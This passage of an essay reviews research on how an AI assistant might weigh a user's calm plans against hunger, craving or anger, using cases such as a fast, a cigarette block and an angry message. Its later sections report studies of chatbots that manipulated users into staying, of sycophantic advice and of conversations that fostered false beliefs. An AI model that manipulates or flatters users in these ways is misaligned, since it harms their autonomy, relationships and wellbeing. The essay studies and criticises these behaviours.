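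This setting favoured learning because feedback was quick and clear, and people were rewarded for getting it right. Learning is usually harder in ordinary life. A planner who sticks with the apple never finds out how good the crisps would have been, and one who eats the crisps seldom remembers the forecast. This may partly explain why people still misjudge hunger after thousands of meals.

The agents were learning about other people, though, so the experiment didn't test whether people can learn to forecast themselves. The agents did improve at the task they practised, so a diary of evening snacks might well improve the planner's forecasts of them, but there is little reason to expect it to help with cigarettes or dental pain.

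### Collecting judgements twice, and after reflection

An AI assistant could take over the record-keeping, and researchers have built a system that does something similar. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) object that developers usually train and evaluate language models on ratings people give right after reading an answer, before acting on it. Their browser extension, BITE, collects one rating at that point and another later. A language model sorts each conversation into one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or fitness. When the user opens an email that is on the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation, the extension shows the original exchange and prompts the user to say whether they would now rate it differently.

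Eight people used BITE for two weeks. They rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them. One participant confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy was no longer in force.

The drop in trust is weak evidence of a general pattern. It was statistically significant (p = .045), but none of the other four qualities with reported results changed significantly, and all the ratings came from eight people. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't tell better judgement from hindsight bias, and that asking people so often may have made them more critical. They also didn't claim that the later rating was correct.

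BITE does not deliberately sample hot states. It doesn't record whether the user is hungry, tired or upset, and about 69 per cent of the conversations concerned homework. An email prompts its second question, whether or not the user's feelings have changed. If someone did ask for a meal suggestion while ravenous, a rating 44 hours later would show the assistant what they thought once the hunger had passed, but not that the two ratings came from different states. Recording the person's state with each rating would be a small addition to the design and would provide the kind of comparison needed to estimate α.

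Reflective dialogue is meant to improve a person's judgement before anyone acts on it. In the system built by Blair and colleagues, a language model suggests considerations that the user may have overlooked. In one study, participants judged whether a character gathering apples on a small grid was behaving respectfully. The system predicted their judgements with 68 per cent accuracy, against 59 per cent without the dialogue. In a second study, participants decided whom a self-driving car should spare, and accuracy was 65 per cent with the dialogue and 53 per cent without it.

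Neither task puts anyone in a hot state or asks them to imagine one. The dialogue could include questions about such states, such as how hungry the planner will be at ten o'clock. But the planner would answer while full, so the question could remind them that they will be hungry without helping them feel how strong the hunger will be. The system's suggestions can also shape the answer. Several participants in the apple study revised what they meant by "respectful" after the system proposed alternatives.

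The driving study suggests that effort might be better spent on collecting more examples of a person's own decisions. An ordinary neural network that learned from 30 of these reached 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 65 per cent for the reflective system, which had only six. In the apple study, however, 30 examples were not enough to beat reflection. Reflection is therefore valuable when examples are scarce, but it cannot always replace them. For hot states, the examples that matter are judgements people make while hungry or in pain, and calm discussion cannot produce those.

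### Whether language models can predict people in hot states

An assistant might not need to ask if its language model could predict what a hungry or frightened person will do. The available tests give reasons for caution, though most concern choices about money.

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked several models to predict a large collection of human choices between gambles, such as a certain $5 or an even chance of $10. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the simple rule of always taking the gamble with the higher average payoff. People's real choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions correlated with the real choices at 0.61, and the best model's predictions correlated at 0.64.

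Liu and colleagues also asked models to infer people's preferences from their choices. GPT-4o's inferences closely matched those of human judges, with a correlation of 0.97, apparently because people, like the models, assume that others are more rational than they are. A model can therefore seem to understand people very well and still predict their behaviour poorly.

If the same assumption extends to hunger and craving, a model would overestimate how often people keep to their sensible plans, just as the calm planner does. This is a guess, because choosing between gambles on a screen needn't involve strong feeling. The models are also from 2024, and newer ones may predict people better.

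One could instead instruct a model to answer as if it were afraid. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Sparks of Rationality* with a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B. Without any emotional instruction, the model gambled almost exactly when the gamble had the higher average payoff. When told to feel fear, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. Fear makes people more cautious too, but the model exaggerated this effect. An instruction to feel sad made the model more wary of unknown odds, whereas research suggests that sadness makes people less wary of them.

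Tak and colleagues also tried adding a pattern associated with an emotion directly to the model's internal activity. The results were more lifelike, in that fear made the model cautious but a better payoff could still lead it to take a risk. But the effects were smaller and less reliable. Both methods test how a model itself chooses under an induced emotion, not whether it can predict what a particular frightened person would choose. Neither experiment covered hunger, craving or pain.

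Other findings are mixed. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences but often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs. But four large models differed sharply on a question about how people weigh probabilities. None ever gave the typical human answer. GPT-4 gave the rational answer 92 per cent of the time, Llama 3 70B did so 28 per cent of the time, and Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro never did.

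The evidence conflicts on whether language models are more or less patient than people. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found that language models discounted delayed rewards three to eight times less steeply than people. Under the hyperbolic formula, with delays in days, a person with the paper's human discount rate (k = 0.013) would value $100 in 30 days at about $72 now, while a model with a k of 0.004 would value it at about $89. Yet *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites earlier research in which models discounted the future *more* than people do. In the experiments by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, reasoning step by step made one small model more impatient and a larger one more patient. An assistant that used its own model's choices as a stand-in for the user's could therefore be too patient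 or too impatient, depending on the model and the prompt.

None of these studies ran the test the planner would need, in which a model is given a calm person's plan, predicts what that person will choose when hungry, and is checked against the actual choice. The Amsterdam snack study's results are poorly suited to this test because they have been in print since 1998, and a model could repeat them from its training data without being able to predict anyone's choices. A fair test would need new choices from people whose hunger, craving or pain the researchers had measured. It should also check whether the model predicts better than two simple baselines, the person's own forecast and the average choice of other people in the same state.

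## What an assistant should do when calm and heated wishes conflict

After lunch our planner asked an AI assistant to order an apple for ten o'clock, and at ten they ask for crisps. The assistant doesn't know the planner's α, or exactly how the crisps will affect the next morning. It can still act sensibly by working through five steps:

1. Find out which state each wish came from. The planner may mention being starving, or the assistant can ask.
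2. Take each state's word on what the person will live through in that state. The hungry planner is the better judge of how good the crisps will be, and the calm planner of how bad a sluggish morning is. A strong craving for a drug is a different matter, since it doesn't show that the person will enjoy the drug.
3. Check whether the user foresaw the present situation when they made the plan. Someone who expected ordinary hunger may not have expected to miss dinner.
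4. Compare the harm that each mistake would do, and how easily the person could undo it.
5. Comply, ask, delay or remind the user of the plan.

The comparison of harms can make up for a lot of ignorance. Let p be the probability that the heated wish is mistaken, a the harm of wrongly following it, and b the harm of wrongly keeping to the calm plan. Following the heated wish does less expected harm when p·a < (1 − p)·b, which means when

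p < b / (a + b)

Suppose the assistant knows the values in the earlier example but not whether the crisps will make the next morning worse by 1 or by 4. If the harm is 4, ordering them loses 7 − 6 = 1. If it is 1, refusing them loses 9 − 7 = 2. The assistant should therefore order the crisps unless it is more than two-thirds sure that the harm is 4. Both losses are small, so a quick question is enough. When the harms are very unequal, a rough guess at p is enough. If a is 1 and b is 50, the assistant should follow the heated wish unless it is about 98 per cent sure that the wish is mistaken.

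Delay works best when waiting does little harm and the person will be calm when living with the result. It rarely suits a meal, because a meal is worth most while the person is hungry.

### A fast and a report of faintness

A user who is fasting asks the assistant in the morning not to order any food before six that evening. At three o'clock they say they feel faint and ask for a sandwich. The assistant should order it, because the faintness is evidence about their body that they did not have when they made the plan. They can start another fast tomorrow, but they may be badly hurt if they faint on the stairs.

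The closest arrangement in medicine is the self-binding directive, in which psychiatric patients agree in advance to treatment that they may refuse during a crisis. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that patients cannot revoke such a directive in the circumstances for which they wrote it. For *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven patients, thirteen professionals and one policy expert in the Netherlands, where these directives are legally enforceable. The risk the interviewees raised most was that the instructions might prove unworkable, for instance because the crisis took an unexpected course. The fasting user is in a similar position if they planned for hunger but became faint.

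The user might have added, "Even if I say I feel faint." The assistant should still order the sandwich, because in the morning the user could only guess how faint they would feel. Van Melle and colleagues recommended that professionals follow a directive unless doing so would break the law or professional standards, and an assistant needs a similar exception for safety.

It should also tell the user to sit down, ask whether they take insulin, and suggest medical help if the faintness doesn't pass, but it shouldn't delay the order while it waits for answers. The exception is when the user is fasting before an anaesthetic. Eating could then be dangerous, and they should call the hospital at once.

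If the user reports only hunger, the case for the plan is stronger, since they expected to be hungry. The assistant can reasonably remind them of the plan, but it should order the food if they confirm they want it.

### A spending limit late at night

Another user has set a £50 limit on shopping after eleven at night. At one in the morning, they want to buy a £180 jacket. The assistant should follow the calm plan, because the user made the rule for this situation. Like the person who buys a tent on an enthusiastic day, they probably overestimate how much they will enjoy the purchase, since they will wear the jacket on many ordinary days when tonight's enthusiasm has gone. The most they could lose by waiting until morning is a sale price, so the assistant can save the jacket in the basket and remind them of the limit.

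Banks already offer something similar for gambling. When customers of the British bank Monzo block gambling payments, they choose how long they must wait before they can remove the block, from two days to a year.

The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-3384239* describes a customer, Mr F, who asked Monzo in July 2020 to remove his gambling block immediately. An employee told him this normally took 48 hours, but asked him several questions and then removed it without the wait. He complained that he had gambled and lost money as a result. One complaint can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that answering a few questions isn't the same as waiting for an urge to pass.

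The limit shouldn't apply to everything. A user stranded at one in the morning may need a £70 taxi, which has nothing to do with the shopping they were trying to control. The late hour also doesn't prove that a user is in a hot state, since some people work nights and shop calmly at one.

### A block on cigarette orders

A smoker trying to quit asks the assistant to refuse all cigarette orders for a month. Four days later they are desperate and ask for a packet.

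The user made the rule because they expected to crave cigarettes. They may have underestimated the craving, but if they had predicted it better, they would probably have made the rule stricter, not dropped it. Refusing will mean an unpleasant evening for them, while a packet could end their attempt to quit. The assistant should keep the block in place and remind them why they wanted it.

The assistant should also ask whether the user has changed their mind about quitting or still wants to quit but badly wants a cigarette. Frankfurt's unwilling addict would give the second answer, and the block serves that person's own goal. Someone who says they no longer want to quit may have changed their priorities, or may be saying so only because of the craving. The assistant can distinguish these cases by starting a waiting period that the user agreed to in advance, perhaps a day, and lifting the block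 if the user still wants it lifted at the end.

The user can still walk to a shop. This makes the refusal much milder than physical restraint, and also less effective.

A reminder alone might not be enough. *Effects of a Behavioural Commitment Scheme on Study Regularity* (2026) describes an online course that learners could enter only if they had booked a time to study. The scheme succeeded, whereas an earlier experiment that only encouraged students to schedule their work found no effect. But the two studies took place in different settings, and the newer one did not randomly assign learners to the scheme.

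### An angry message

The last user has regretted several late-night quarrels and asks the assistant not to let them send messages to their brother while angry. At midnight they dictate a furious one and tell the assistant to send it.

The assistant should hold the message until morning. The brother can't unread it, and he and the user will live with its effects long after the anger has passed. If wrongly sending it would do a harm of 30 and wrongly holding it overnight a harm of 2, the assistant should send it only if the chance that sending it is wrong is below 2/32, or about 6 per cent. Without the user's earlier request, the assistant could ask whether they wanted to wait, but would have no authority to hold the message once they said no.

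If an assistant has held a user's angry message to their brother overnight, it should show them the draft in the morning and ask what they still want to say. If it deleted the draft, it would be assuming the anger had no basis. The brother may have treated the user badly for years, and the calm user may now underestimate how much it hurt. Some messages shouldn't wait, such as a warning that the brother is too drunk to drive the children home.

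The assistant should also be careful about improving the message. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, describes about 50 conversations in which people had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, mostly to partners, former partners and relatives. They often regretted it immediately, and some said "it wasn't me". They regretted sending words that didn't feel like their own, and the study doesn't show that they were angry at the time. But if an assistant sharpens an angry person's message, that person could regret both sending it in anger and using words that don't feel like their own.

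### Taking an instruction from a calm user

The instructions these users left were not necessarily good ones. An assistant can help improve an instruction when the user gives it, and should start by telling them how well such plans usually work. In the Philippine smoking trial, about two-thirds of those who signed a contract failed. *Monzo calls for mandatory gambling blocks on bank accounts* reports University of Bristol research in which half of the people who turned on a gambling block had since spent less on gambling, or nothing, though some of them might have cut down anyway. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which people who tried to resist a temptation reported failing about 30 per cent of the time for smoking, 35 per cent for shopping and 76 per cent for television, social media and the like. A user who hears such figures and still expects never to slip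 may need a stronger arrangement than they think.

Next, the assistant should ask what would justify an exception. "Only in an emergency" is too vague. One of the Dutch patients had a directive that allowed "a bit of excitement", but found it hard to say when excitement became the start of a manic episode. Feeling faint, paying for a journey home or warning someone of danger are easier to recognise. A trusted person can also help. Another patient's sister reported that the patient was unwell when professionals saw nothing wrong, and within weeks it was clear that the sister was right.

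The user also needs a way out, but it is hard to decide how difficult that should be. Lukoff and colleagues explained that people easily bypass weak limits on their phone use but get frustrated with strict ones and abandon them. They built an app that let people switch between a version of YouTube that opened with a search box and one that opened with recommendations. In a three-week trial with 46 people, being able to switch made participants feel more in control and more satisfied, and fit their goals better. That is encouraging for mild temptations, but the researchers also cited a tool whose users gradually moved to easier settings. Someone who craves nicotine probably needs a way out that takes longer than tapping a screen.

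People may differ in how long a wait they want. GamCare's *Monzo blocks £9 million in gambling transactions in 2024 alone* reports that 41 per cent of users chose the longest wait, twelve months, while Focus Gaming News' *Monzo sees rise in use of gambling block function in the UK* reports that 75 per cent chose 48 hours. The two figures can't both be true of the same customers at the same time, and neither shows which wait works best, so the assistant should let users choose.

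Monzo also lets customers write a note that they will see if they try to remove the block. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 4572354*, the bank may ask customers who have discussed gambling problems with it whether their situation has changed since they turned on the block. An assistant could usefully ask the same question, because the user can then report something they hadn't foreseen.

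Finally, the instruction should have a review date. Some people interviewed in the Netherlands worried that old directives no longer matched what patients wanted, and one patient said she could make hers more detailed after each illness. A user who reviews a smoking block on a calm morning may again underestimate the craving. The assistant should therefore ask the user for a short comment during the craving and show it to them at the review.

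All this has to be brief. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026) found that people who used more elaborate chatbots to set goals were less committed to them and less inclined to act. For the smoker, a few lines would do: no cigarette orders until 1 December, a day's wait before cancelling the plan, a note about why they are quitting, and a review on the final day.

### When the procedure gives no answer

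Sometimes the steps don't show which wish to follow, because neither wish rests on a factual mistake and neither choice would do much harm. The planner may have predicted the hunger correctly and know how the next morning will feel, but at ten that night care less about the morning than they did after lunch.

Defenders of calm reflection would still put calm wishes ahead of heated ones. Many people who have experienced severe hot states would agree. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed answers from 565 people who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. Some 82 per cent of them supported letting people bind themselves to a treatment plan that they might reject when ill. Most supporters said that illness distorted their thinking.

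Defenders of the hot state can point out that 26 of the 65 people who rejected the idea said their thinking when ill was valid. The survey doesn't settle who is right, because only about 6 per cent of the people who received it replied. Most were presumably well when they did, so it largely records calm people's opinions of their other state. Mania is also far more disruptive than hunger for crisps.

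People who think choices alone can't show which wish is the real one would tell the assistant to stop looking for it. The assistant still needs a default, and a fair one would depend on whether the user meant to bind themselves. If they did, and foresaw this kind of situation, the assistant should keep to the plan and offer the agreed way out. If they only ordered an apple in advance, the assistant should mention the order and then do what they ask now, because it has no reason to hold them to an earlier choice that wasn't a deliberate commitment.

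This default lets people make binding rules for themselves while calm and leaves every other decision to the person in the situation. It therefore gives less protection to people who never think to make a rule. That is a drawback, but the alternative is for the assistant to make rules for them.

### Approval now and approval later

Developers could test a procedure like this by asking users whether they approve of what the assistant did, but the answer may depend on when they ask. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues used an AI model to look for conversations that could give users false beliefs, or in which users left moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. In a sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Claude, those with moderate or severe signs of these problems got a thumbs-up more often than average.

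When users showed signs of having acted against their own values, approval was well below average. Regret was one of the signs the researchers looked for, so low ratings were to be expected. When users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them, approval was above average. An assistant can therefore learn from later disapproval that someone regrets a message, but not that they made a mistake they haven't noticed. The researchers also looked at each conversation separately, so they missed any regret that people felt the next day and didn't mention to Claude.

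In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it friendlier and more personal for some participants and more distant for others. In the first conversation, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points.

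Yet people who had talked to the friendlier versions scored about 6 points higher on both sadness when conversations ended and intention to seek AI companionship. A month of conversations with these versions did not discernibly improve their emotional or social health. Across all versions, 23 per cent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The friendlier versions produced roughly one extra case of this for every 23 users.

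This resembles the separation of wanting from liking in addiction, though Kirk and colleagues classified people by their sadness at parting, which is very different from a drug craving. The stronger lesson is that a developer who collected ratings only after the first conversation would overestimate how much people would like the friendlier AI a month later.

Later approval can also mislead, because using an AI can change what people want. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports experiments in which sharing emotions with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human next time. They chose immediately afterwards, so the effect may have been brief. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) included a three-week experiment on AI that flatters and agrees with people seeking advice about personal situations. If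 such an AI makes friends seem like hard work, its users may approve of it more as their other relationships get worse.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with the AI predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with others. But almost two-thirds of the original group were missing from the second survey, and people may have turned to the AI because their lives were already going badly.

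None of these studies recorded whether people were hungry, craving or angry when they gave their ratings. They compare early judgements with later ones, which isn't quite the same as comparing heated judgements with calm ones. Still, a developer shouldn't treat a thumbs-up at midnight as proof that the assistant was right to send the angry message. The developer should also ask the user a few days later, and check outcomes that don't depend on approval, such as whether the brothers are speaking to each other.

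### Privacy, paternalism and commercial interest

None of the four cases requires an assistant to monitor a user's voice, typing, purchases or heart rate to find out what state they are in. Users can say how they feel, or choose simple rules such as a limit after eleven o'clock. With monitoring, the company behind the assistant would also know when each customer is easiest to tempt.

If a record would help, the assistant can keep it on the user's device. The browser extension built by Gebreegziabher and colleagues stored browsing activity locally and asked permission to share only the activity between a conversation and a later related email. Still, one of its eight users found the research "a bit personal". Local storage also doesn't stop an assistant from using what it knows to sell things. The assistant should infer hot states from sensors only if the user has asked it to, and accept that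 it will sometimes fail to notice that someone is angry.

The procedure could also become paternalistic. An assistant that starts by correcting forecasts may end up replacing the user's priorities with its own, which Sharma and colleagues warned could disempower people "however well-intentioned" it was. Good information doesn't remove this risk, because it is often hard to tell a bad forecast from an unusual priority. Limits on what the assistant may do are more useful. It may ask one question, but should delay a request further only if the user has instructed it to. It should explain why it is asking and accept the answer. If a user says they know how tired they will be tomorrow and want to stay up anyway, the assistant shouldn't ask again.

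The commercial objection is harder to answer, because companies can use the research selectively. A food-delivery company could argue that hungry people know best what food is worth to them, and a subscription service could dismiss an angry request to cancel as a passing mood. Continued use doesn't show that people are getting what they want, either. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested five manipulative chatbot responses to a user saying goodbye, and found that the type of response affected how long people stayed and how much they wrote. Some stayed out of curiosity, and the researchers suggested that others may have written back because they were angry.

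Legal duties would help. Benthall and Shekman listed duties that others had proposed for AI assistants, including avoiding conflicts of interest, disclosing potential ones and being open about what the system is designed to maximise. These were still proposals at the time, so a company could ignore them unless some other law applied.

Two simpler rules would be easier to check. An assistant should never delay a request to cancel a subscription, end a conversation or spend less because the user is in a hot state. The company should publish how often its assistant sides with the heated wish over the calm one, with separate figures for decisions that earn the company money and decisions that cost it money. If the assistant accepts orders from hungry customers but questions cancellations by angry ones, the company should have to explain why.
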